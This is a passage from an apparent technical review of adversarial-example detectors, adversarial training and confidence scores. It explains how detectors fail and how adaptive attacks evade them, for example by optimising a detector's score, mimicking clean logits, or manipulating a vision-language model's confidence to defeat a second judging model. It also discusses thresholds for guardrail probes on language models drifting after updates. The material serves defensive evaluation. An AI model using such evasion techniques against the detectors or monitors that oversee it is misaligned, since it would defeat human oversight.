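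In a CIFAR-10 network trained with a random start and a budget of 16/255, a few abnormal examples were present from early on. When the network collapsed in the ninth pass through the data, their number rose to 19 times its earlier level, and one pass later it was about 66 times the earlier level. Within the ninth pass, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly 0% in 18 batches. The drop in loss on the abnormal examples also grew to 43 times its earlier size.

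Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted loss surface produces abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the surface further, which produces more of them. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. They therefore added a penalty for the number of abnormal examples, the drop in their loss, and changes in their logits that are larger than those of normal examples. At 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 23.9% with the penalty and 0% without it. Ten-step PGD training reached 29.3%, but took about five times as long.

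Penalizing the number of abnormal examples, the drop in their loss, or both still left the network with 0% accuracy under PGD. The network kept some robustness only when the penalty also limited the change in logits. This suggests that the abnormal examples are mainly a symptom of a surface that changes too sharply.

### Energy before and after the collapse

Energy-based analyses support this reading. Mirza and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, tracked the difference in energy, which is low when the logits are large, between the clean image *x* and its attacked version *x*\* during training:

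$$\Delta E = E(x) - E(x^*)$$

In one-step training with a random start, the clean and attacked energies were similar until the collapse. Then ΔE rose sharply, and the clean energy was far above the attacked energy for most training images. An energy-based detector would therefore rank clean and attacked images in the wrong order. The fast gradient sign method raises the energy on an undefended network, so the reversal here comes from training and not from the one-step attack alone.

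Mirza and colleagues also found that the number of abnormal examples predicts collapse poorly. Training with and without Lin and colleagues' penalty produced nearly the same number until shortly before the unpenalized network collapsed. The early abnormal examples had low energy and low loss, and ones with high energy and high loss appeared just before the collapse. Even these are not enough to cause collapse, because networks trained with TRADES and another robust training method, GAT, produced many of them without collapsing. These methods don't use the ordinary loss to generate their attacks, however, and when Mirza and colleagues attacked the same networks with the ordinary loss, the abnormal examples had low energy and low loss again. They conclude that distorted decision boundaries cause the collapse and that abnormal examples are a by-product.

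The energies can also separate during training with multi-step attacks, but differently. Mirza and colleagues found that ΔE fell during robust overfitting, when accuracy keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Since the energies had been similar before, this fall should leave attacked images with higher energy than clean ones, which is the order a detector needs. But they measured ΔE on training images, so the order on new images could differ.

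Successful adversarial training tends to bring the energies of clean and attacked inputs closer together. Mirza and colleagues (2024) found that more robust models had a smaller gap between the two, and that the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard all had a small gap. *Your Classifier Can Do More* describes the two energy distributions as nearly indistinguishable in robust classifiers. Using an energy threshold to detect attacks on such a model would work little better than guessing, even though its scores aren't reversed.

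*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) proposes an explanation for why the gap closes, based on the joint energy *E*(*x*, *y*), the negative of the true class's logit. During ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each attack found a nearby image with higher joint energy, and the weight update then lowered that image's energy. Repeating this flattens the energy around real images, but only if the attack finds the high-energy points, which a one-step attack stops doing after a collapse. Mirza and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore adds a term to the training loss that smooths the energy directly, and reports that this prevents both catastrophic and robust overfitting on several benchmarks.

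### Checking for a weak attack

When attacked inputs score higher than clean ones, the simplest check is to compare each image's true-class probability before and after the attack. If that probability rises on average, the attack is not reaching the maximum loss, and the high scores are weak evidence about inputs that fool the model. The same check would help with streaming models, where attacks can become outdated as training continues.

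A rougher version of this check uses accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues divide accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of a defective attack. This catches label leaking on ImageNet, where the ratio reached 1.16, but it would have missed the collapse of Grabinski and colleagues' network, where the ratio was just under 1. Testing that network with PGD reveals the collapse.

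The stronger attack needs enough steps. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Repeating the one-step attack with smaller budgets also helps. If a smaller step fools more images than a full one, the loss probably peaks before the full step. This test wouldn't reveal the kind of collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found with DeepFool.

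Robustness collapses so quickly that it has to be checked often during training. *Fast is better than free* measures PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stops when it drops. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tests a batch of validation images every 20 batches and switches temporarily to PGD training if the network has overfitted. Pan found that the cosine between the one-step and PGD directions gave an earlier warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before robustness dropped. None of the statistics Pan recorded once per pass through the data gave a consistent warning.

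## What a reversed score does to a detector

A detector's threshold stays where the defender set it, even when training changes the model's scores. In the USPS experiment of Cairns and colleagues, a threshold of 0.99 falls between the undefended model's average match scores for clean inputs (0.997) and adversarial inputs (0.987). After selective adversarial training, both averages are below the threshold, and the clean average (0.968) is lower than the adversarial one (0.983).

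These averages imply many false alarms. If every match score is at least 0.90, the vigilance in that experiment, a clean average of 0.968 requires at least 32% of clean inputs to score below 0.99. The minimum occurs when those inputs score exactly 0.90 and the rest score 1. The same calculation gives a minimum of 17% for adversarial inputs. A defender would probably notice so many false alarms and lower the threshold until the detector again rejected, say, 5% of clean inputs. The number of alarms would then look normal, but the detector could be missing nearly every attack.

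### From AUROC to a detection rate

Cairns and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.72 before this training and 0.38 after it, but not how many attacks a given threshold catches. Estimating that requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that clean and adversarial scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let *d* be the number of standard deviations by which the clean mean exceeds the adversarial mean, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between a random clean score and a random adversarial one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

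$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

A threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations below the clean mean. The share of attacks below it is

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

For an AUROC of 0.72, *d* is 0.824 and the detection rate is Φ(−0.821), or about 21%. For an AUROC of 0.38, *d* is −0.432 and the detection rate is Φ(−2.077), or about 2%. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of the adversarial ones.

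These rates are illustrative, not measured. Real match scores can't be normally distributed because they can't exceed 1, but the calculation still holds if some order-preserving transformation of the scores would make both groups normal with equal spread. Other distributions give different detection rates. For example, if 44% of attacks scored below every clean input and the other 56% scored just like clean inputs, the AUROC would also be 0.72, but the detector would catch 47% of attacks.

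The reversal also affects the inputs that get through. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, which produces 495 false alarms. If it detects 21% of adversarial inputs, they make up 0.83% of the accepted inputs, down from 1% of all inputs. If it detects only 2%, they make up 1.03%, slightly more than with no detector, and anyone reviewing the rejected inputs by hand has to check 497 of them to find two attacks.

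### When a new threshold is enough

Under the same assumption, changing the threshold cannot make up for a reversed order. At an AUROC of 0.38, every threshold rejects a larger share of clean inputs than of adversarial ones, and catching half of the attacks would mean rejecting 67% of clean inputs. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either if it leaves them in the same order.

A new threshold does work when a model update shifts the scores without reordering them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a language model's internal activations and flag prompts with high scores as harmful. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version but kept the probe and threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by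 more than half in one.

The largest rise in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC went from 0.917 to 0.911. In the comparison where false alarms fell, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged also fell, from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Recomputing the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons. The AUROC can therefore look fine after an update that leaves the threshold badly wrong. In the ARTMAP case, the scores can rank inputs in the wrong order even though the threshold looks fine.

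A threshold can also fail on new data when the model stays the same. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold gave 5% false alarms in the subject area used to set it. In other areas the median rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26–31%. The detector still ranked inputs well across areas. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a cough-recognition system rejected recordings too far from a set of reference coughs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% on validation data to 34.3% on test data. The reference coughs came from the validation data, so distances there were misleadingly short. Match scores could mislead in the same way if a defender set the threshold on training images, which lie inside the boxes that absorbed them.

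Shire and Kim also propose a quick check that needs only stored benign prompts. It compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after an update, and uses a normal distribution to estimate the new false-alarm rate. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the same threshold is only 1.39 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 8%. The check raises an alarm when the estimated rate at least doubles or halves. Across many layers of the updated models, it caught 91.8% of the cases in which the real rate had changed that much, compared with 1.9% for a check based on AUROC, and it correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases.

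On USPS, a similar check would probably detect the fall in clean scores, but it couldn't show that adversarial inputs now score higher, because that requires attacked inputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns of a related problem with language models that grade other models' answers, where a single measure of drift can mix up failures that need opposite remedies.

### Reversing the rule or rejecting both ends

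If adversarial inputs score higher, the defender can reject high scores instead of low ones, which turns an AUROC of 0.38 into 0.62. The same calculation then gives a *d* of 0.432 and a detection rate of Φ(−1.213), or about 11%. That is better than the 2% caught by rejecting low scores, but only about half of what the detector caught before adversarial training.

The reversed rule is also fragile because it works only while every attack pushes the score upwards, and attacks on deep networks can push confidence either way depending on where they stop. A two-sided band rejects both unusually low and unusually high scores, so it avoids the need to choose a direction. The table applies the normal-distribution assumption to two attacks, one that keeps the usual order of scores and one that reverses it. Each rule rejects 5% of clean inputs, with the band rejecting 2.5% at each end.

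| Rule | Attacks caught, AUROC 0.72 | Attacks caught, AUROC 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject low scores | 21% | 2% |
| Reject high scores | 0.7% | 11% |
| Reject both ends | 13% | 7% |

An attacker who knew that the defender had reversed the rule could switch attacks and cut detection from 11% to under 1%. The band can't be evaded this way because it rejects scores at both ends, but it catches fewer attacks than a one-sided rule that rejects the correct end. Rejecting 5% from each end would raise the band's detection rates to 21% and 13%, but would also reject twice as many clean inputs.

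A band is most useful when attacks fall outside the clean range on both sides. If 38% of attacks scored below every clean input and 62% scored above every clean input, the AUROC would be 0.38, yet a band could catch all of them without rejecting any clean inputs. The defender therefore needs to see the score distributions as well as the AUROC. The upper cut-off can be hard to set for Fuzzy ARTMAP, because inputs that fit a category perfectly all get the top score of 1. If more than 5% of clean inputs score exactly 1, no upper cut-off can reject just 5% of them.

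### Refitting the detector on attacked inputs

The defender could also train a new detector on clean and attacked inputs to learn which scores are suspicious. This can work even when adversarial inputs score higher than clean ones, but the detector then depends on the attacks in its training data. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) describes this as the main limitation of detectors trained on known attacks. Uelwer and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem when they fitted a single threshold to two attacks at once.

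Kalita and Singh measured a similar dependence with image corruptions. They combined softmax confidence with a consistency score, which measures how stable an image's label and confidence are under six mild changes such as blurring and JPEG compression. For noisy images, adding the consistency score raised the AUROC for finding errors by 0.13 when they fitted the combination on the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on all the other families of corruption. For blurred images, fitting on the other families lowered the AUROC by 0.046. These were ordinary corruptions, not attacks, and an attacker who can choose the perturbation could be even harder to anticipate.

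### Rejecting errors instead of attacks

A score that can't detect attacks may still be useful for deciding when a classifier should give no answer. The theory of this reject option goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *t*, the best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − *t*, so the cut-off is 0.8 when *t* is 0.2. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. If an attack gives a wrong class a confidence of 0.99, the input is above the cut-off and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

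Neural networks rarely provide exact probabilities, so *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses labelled data to choose a rejection rule. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The user sets a maximum risk, and the method looks for a rule that meets it with high probability while keeping coverage as high as possible. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes this from fixing the coverage and then minimizing the risk. A threshold that always keeps 95% of clean inputs fixes the coverage on those inputs, regardless of the error rate.

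The risk limit applies to inputs from the same distribution as the labelled data, which normally contains no attacks. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 clean inputs, and the rule rejects 200 inputs, including 80 of the errors. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. If 100 successful attacks then arrive and all score above the threshold, the risk rises to 120 out of 900, or 13.3%. The rule still ranks clean errors as well as before, but the risk limit no longer holds.

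An ideal score for this purpose, according to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, but it doesn't have to rank clean inputs above attacked ones. Kalita and Singh's results show the difference with an attack they designed to keep its predictions stable under the six mild changes. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of only 0.05, because attacked images were more stable than clean ones. Among the attacked images, however, it separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.82. Only 9% of these attacks changed the predicted label, and the images whose label changed tended to be less stable than the rest.

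That second figure covers attacked images only, but a deployed system receives both clean and attacked images. Suppose clean inputs with correct predictions score 0.7, successful attacks 0.8 and failed attacks 0.9. Among the attacked inputs, the score separates errors from correct predictions perfectly. In a stream with as many clean inputs as failed attacks, it does no better than guessing, because every error scores above all the clean inputs and below all the failed attacks.

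A score can also detect attacks without separating wrong predictions from correct ones. If a perturbation leaves a recognizable trace, a detector may find every attacked image, including those the classifier still gets right, but provide no information about which clean images the classifier gets wrong.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably improve the ranking of errors, even when it improves accuracy. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. IKL-AT, a recent variant, averaged 69.9% accuracy over clean and attacked images, compared with 68.1% for standard adversarial training. But it did slightly worse on a measure of how many errors a classifier accepts across all thresholds (8.00 against 7.85, where lower is better). More accurate models normally do better on this measure, so IKL-AT's ranking must have been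 worse. Under AutoAttack, three strong existing methods could answer only 18–26% of images while keeping the error rate on those answers to 5% or less.

The choice of attack also affects these results. IKL-AT classified about four percentage points more images correctly under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, but it did worse on the same measure, scoring 14.1 under PGD and 12.1 under AutoAttack in one training setup. This is probably because the standard AutoAttack code returns the original image when every attack on it fails. The correct predictions then come from unaltered images, which should make errors easier to rank. Testing under AutoAttack alone could therefore make a reject option look better than it would be against PGD.

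### A validation procedure

Cairns and colleagues advise against reusing a threshold from an undefended model on an adversarially trained one. They recommend validating the threshold together with the training method.

1. **Attack the final model.** Finish all training first, then generate attacks on the exact version that will go into use. On USPS, a Fuzzy ARTMAP model trained on offline attacks had an average accuracy of 63.8% against attacks made on a separate network, but 12.6% against attacks made on the model itself.

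2. **Use attacks that stop in different places.** Include one that stops just past the decision boundary, PGD at several budgets, one that uses no gradients and one that targets the detector's score. Check that each attack lowers the true-class probability on average.

3. **Plot four groups of scores.** Use images that played no part in training, and separate clean images with correct predictions, clean images with wrong ones, failed attacks and successful attacks. Plot the score that the detector will actually use, and keep the full distributions as well as the averages.

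4. **Calculate a separate AUROC for each attack.** Two equally common attacks with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.38 average to 0.55, which hides the reversal. The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, a score that carries no information will give an AUROC anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58 about 95% of the time.

5. **Set the threshold on separate clean inputs from real use.** As *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out for detectors of harmful prompts, curated benign data can differ substantially from what real users send. Record the share of clean inputs that the threshold rejects and the share of each attack that it catches. If an attack reverses the order, don't rely on a low-score threshold to detect it. Test the ranking of errors separately before using the score as a reject option.

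6. **Repeat all of this after every retraining.** A check on stored clean inputs can show quickly whether the false-alarm rate has moved, but only new attacks on the retrained model can show whether the order has reversed.

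## Detectors tested by attacks on the score itself

Most of the score reversals described so far were side effects of where an attack stopped or how a model was trained. An attacker who knows the detector can also cause a reversal deliberately by searching for an input that both fools the classifier and scores well, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did with energy and confidence. This can work on any model whose score the attacker can optimize, even if ordinary attacks lower that score.

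### One attack with two goals

To get past a score-based detector, an attacked input needs a wrong label and a score of at least τ. Attackers often search for one by adding the score *s* to the loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, s(x+\delta)\right]$$

The weight λ sets how much the score counts. Every input that meets both goals also meets the first, so a detector can only reduce the number of images an attacker can exploit. The larger that reduction, the more the defender gains, but the detector also raises some false alarms.

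An attack can evade the detector without causing a reversal. If the threshold rejects 5% of clean inputs and every attacked input scores just above it, the detector misses every attacked input. The AUROC is still 0.95, because 95% of clean inputs score higher than the attacked ones. A reversal appears when the attack keeps raising the score after passing the threshold.

The weight λ is easy to get wrong. Suppose the score is the confidence, and a two-class model gives the correct label a probability *p*. Until the label flips, moving the image towards the wrong class raises the loss but lowers the confidence. If the correct class's lead over the other grows by a small amount, the combined objective changes at the rate

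$$(1-p)(\lambda p - 1)$$

For *p* = 0.953, this is positive whenever λ is above 1.05. The attack's first steps then raise confidence in the correct answer, and the attack may fail even though a high-confidence wrong answer exists within the budget. A defender who saw only the failure could mistake it for robustness.

Match scores in Fuzzy ARTMAP can be attacked in the same way, so the undefended model's AUROC of 0.72 would probably be lower against an attacker who targets those scores.

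### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner changed what counts as evidence that a detector works. They tested ten detectors from seven papers, most of which had relied on tests with weak attacks aimed only at the classifier. Three of the detectors used a second neural network to recognize attacked images. The others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or activations, or checked whether a prediction stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

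They first ran a stronger attack that ignored the detectors, and six of the ten detectors already did much worse than their developers had believed. They then wrote new attack objectives that included the detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the results show how much further the attacker has to move the image to evade the detector as well. The table gives average Euclidean distances for three of the detectors.

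| Detector and dataset | Attacks caught if the attack ignores the detector | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector switches off random units in the network and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. It was the strongest of the ten and the only one that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. Fooling it on CIFAR-10 took changes five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

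The first attack on the dropout detector failed and made the detector look robust, since it still caught 60% of the images. The search had trouble balancing the detector's uncertainty measure against the other terms in the objective, because the measure uses softmax probabilities, which can vary by orders of magnitude. A revised attack, with the objective changed to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time.

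Another of the ten detectors rejected images with a low density score, which measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. This is the opposite of the order the detector relies on, though the 80% isn't an AUROC because it compares each attacked image only with its own original.

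On MNIST, the density detector caught ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner then aimed for attacked digits that scored higher than the median training image. An attack that reaches this target brings the AUROC down to 0.5 or less if clean test images score like training images. Their attack raised the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection, because an attacker could train a similar model on separate data and attack that instead. Against the extra-class detector, 98% of these attacks also worked on the defender's model.

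### Adaptive tests with the wrong objective

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing attack techniques to get past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although almost all had reported such tests. In many cases, the developers had tested their defence by optimizing an objective that didn't match what an attacker needs.

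One of these defences adds random noise to an image and flags it if the predicted class loses too much of its lead over another class. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Noise often changes the label of a Carlini–Wagner image, while a PGD image starts with an unusually large lead and so can lose more of it. The detector therefore acts somewhat like a two-sided band, which flags scores that are either too low or too high.

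Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for ordinary values, making the attacked image's logits resemble those of a genuine image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When the researchers added stability under noise to the attack's objective, detection fell to 0%, which is below the detector's false-alarm rate. A two-sided rule can stop attacks that overshoot, but not attacks that copy the scores of clean inputs.

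The same attack will probably be less effective on adversarially trained networks, because it is hard to make an image reproduce another class's logits on these networks. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise detector would work on such a network.

Another defence trains a separate detector for each class, using attacked images as examples to reject. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the class, and the image passes only if that class's detector gives it a high score. The developers tested this with an attack that raised the scores of wrong-class detectors in general, which wasted part of the attack's budget because only the predicted class's detector mattered. Tramèr and co-authors instead targeted one wrong class at a time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version, where the detectors also choose the class, it fell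 from 55% to 37%.

They doubted that a better attack would reduce these figures much further. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Training on attacked inputs may therefore give a detector some real robustness, although 37% was lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. For models trained to reject attacked inputs by confidence, the corresponding test is an attack that maximizes confidence in a wrong class.

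### A score for stability under mild changes

The consistency score that Kalita and Singh tested in October 2026 uses six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. If *S* is the share of changes that keep the predicted label and *D* is the average change in confidence, the score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

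For example, if five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.10 on average, the score is 0.87. Computing it takes seven passes through the network instead of one.

Before running the experiment, they predicted that this score would detect PGD images better than confidence does, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images when the attack is not designed to evade the detector.

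| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of activations under the six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The paper proves that a change can flip a label only if it moves the logits far enough. If γ is the top logit's lead over the second and Δ is the change in the logits, a flip requires

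$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

An image with a lead of 10 therefore keeps its label unless its logits move by at least 7.1. PGD images tend to have large leads, so mild changes that flip their labels must move the logits a long way. Blurring and compression probably do this by partly undoing the attack's pixel pattern. The faint noise seems to disturb the pattern too little, and under noise alone the attacked images were more stable than clean ones at the two larger budgets.

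Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack raises the usual loss and rewards stability under the six changes. They ran it for 20 steps on four of the fourteen networks, with three weights on stability. The last column below is an illustrative estimate, not a measurement. It assumes a normal distribution, as before, and uses a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. The ranges depend on whether the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often or only successful ones.

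| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of consistency score | Attacks that succeed and pass (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 64% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 55–59% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | up to 6% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 74% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 71–73% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | up to 9% |

The attack with the largest weight does the least harm, even though its AUROC makes the detector look like a complete failure. It almost always leaves the label unchanged, and a stable, correctly labeled image is no use to an attacker who wants an error. By these estimates, the attacker does best by ignoring the detector, since about three in four plain PGD attacks at 8/255 would still succeed and pass.

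The low AUROC values also come mainly from failed attacks. At 8/255, 91% of the attacked images kept their labels. Even if all of these scored higher than every clean image, an overall AUROC of 0.05 means that the AUROC for the successful attacks was at most about 0.56, little better than guessing. At 4/255, so few attacks succeeded that the overall AUROC of 0.09 is consistent with the detector catching all of them or none.

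Part of the fall from 100% to 9% may be due to the attack's objective rather than the difficulty of evading the detector. The stability term rewards whichever label the network currently predicts, which at the start is usually the correct one. With a large weight on this term, the attack can score well by making the correct prediction more stable, as happened with a large λ in the two-class example. An attack that rewarded stability only for a wrong label wouldn't have this problem and might succeed more often.

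An attacker can also try several weights on each image and keep whichever attack works, so the share of images at risk is at least as high as in the row with the highest success rate for that budget. Kalita and Singh note that a stronger attack might break the trade-off, and they don't claim robustness. The lower success rate helps a defender only if it persists under stronger attacks.

### Reversing confidence without changing the answer

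An attacker may also leave a model's answer unchanged and alter only how reliable it appears, as in the probe experiments from *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026). The study tested four models that answer questions about images, using three question sets and pixel changes of up to 8/255.

The AUROC in this study measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean attacked images score higher than clean ones. On clean images, the median AUROC over seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 across the twelve combinations of model and question set.

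An attacker who knows which answers are correct can lower the model's confidence in correct answers and raise it in incorrect ones. This attack lowered the median AUROC to 0.09 or less in every combination. A real attacker usually lacks that knowledge, so the researchers also tried an attack that used only the model's confidence, lowering high scores and raising low ones. The AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures they tested this way.

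The second attack works because clean confidence already separates correct from wrong answers fairly well. If a score has an AUROC of 0.78, exactly reversing its order lowers the AUROC to 0.22. An attacker can do more damage by reversing a more informative score.

The study also simulated a system that withholds answers with low confidence, using a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in that test set were correct, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 50%.

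Using a second model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. Its average AUROC over twelve pairs of models was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 when the attack targeted only the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker could use its gradients.

The attacker must control the image and, for the first model, have access to its gradients. Each image needed its own attack, and the attacks transferred poorly between models. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attack could move the scores by a quarter to two thirds. A company that keeps its model private and recompresses uploaded images would therefore be harder to attack, although the study only partially evaluated these defences.

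### Scores too extreme to attack

An attack may also fail because the scores are too extreme for its search to use. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found this in text classifiers. Many text attacks edit words or characters and use the resulting changes in the model's probabilities to guide the search. If the confidence stays near 100% whatever the attacker edits, the probabilities provide almost no guidance.

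They produced this effect with a temperature *T*, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{g_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{g_k/T}}$$

With two classes and a lead of 3, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.953. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the lead to 30 and brings the confidence to within one part in a trillion of 1. The predicted label is the same at every temperature, so any text that fools the original model also fools the rescaled one.

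Some kinds of adversarial training have the same effect by accident. One cause was normalizing the gradients during training. The table shows how accurately models classify film reviews as positive or negative under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | not needed |
| Same model, confidence raised by temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
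| DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD training with normalized gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the apparent gain. In this test, the evaluator fits a single temperature on labelled clean texts to minimize the average loss. The attack then runs on the rescaled model, and the evaluator checks whether the texts it finds also fool the original model. Raina and colleagues recommend including this test in every robustness evaluation.

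Models with extremely low confidence needed a different version of the test because calibrating on clean texts didn't help. Raina and co-authors instead searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in an image detector. Its developers' PGD attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on the gap between logits. The two losses normally give similar results. The attack code used the size of the gradient as well as its direction, and the usual loss has a tiny gradient when the model is confident.

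Temperature scaling gives the attack a usable signal, but with two classes it can't fix a reversed detector, because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

### What a detector claim needs

To show that a detector resists attack, researchers need to run an adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together. The main result should be the share of inputs for which the attack both makes the classifier err and gets past the detector at a fixed threshold. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Researchers should also run the same attack on the classifier alone, because otherwise a low success rate could be due to the classifier or to a poor attack.

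AUROC can't replace that figure, since it can stay high when every attack gets through and collapse when hardly any attack causes an error.

The claim also needs evidence that the attack searched well. More steps, more restarts and a larger budget should eventually stop helping or bring success close to 100%. An attack without gradients should not do better than one with them, and changing the temperature should not make a failed attack work. If the objective combines several terms, the evaluator should try different weights and check that a higher value means a more useful attack. These checks rule out the mistakes that made many earlier detectors look strong, though no set of failed attacks can prove that a better one doesn't exist.

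Results against standard attacks are a useful first step if researchers describe them that way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, slightly vary a network's weights and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. They found that images from targeted PGD clustered separately from clean ones in one CIFAR-10 network, and they call this evidence preliminary. An attacker who knew the method could try to add that correlation to the attack's objective, and the PGD result doesn't show how well the detector would work in that case.

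## Training a model to give attacked inputs low scores

In ordinary adversarial training, the order of clean and adversarial scores is a side effect, as is the limit on confident errors that Wu and colleagues derived. Other methods explicitly train for lower scores on attacked inputs. Some lower the classifier's confidence on attacked images, while others train an extra score or a separate detector. Stronger attacks have reversed part of the gain from one of these methods, and a 2021 theorem makes large gains from any of them unlikely unless classifiers also become more robust.

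### Labels that fade as the attack grows

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed both the attack and the label in adversarial training. Their attack looks for the highest confidence in any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\neq y}\ f_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability of class *k*, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Standard PGD instead minimizes the true-class probability, which can produce a different image when there are more than two classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes, about 0.11 each. A second leaves the true class with 0.20 but gives one wrong class 0.75. The standard loss is higher for the first perturbation, even though almost any confidence threshold would reject the resulting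 image. The new objective is higher for the second, which might pass the threshold because its top class has a probability of 0.75.

The network then trains on the attacked image with a softened label:

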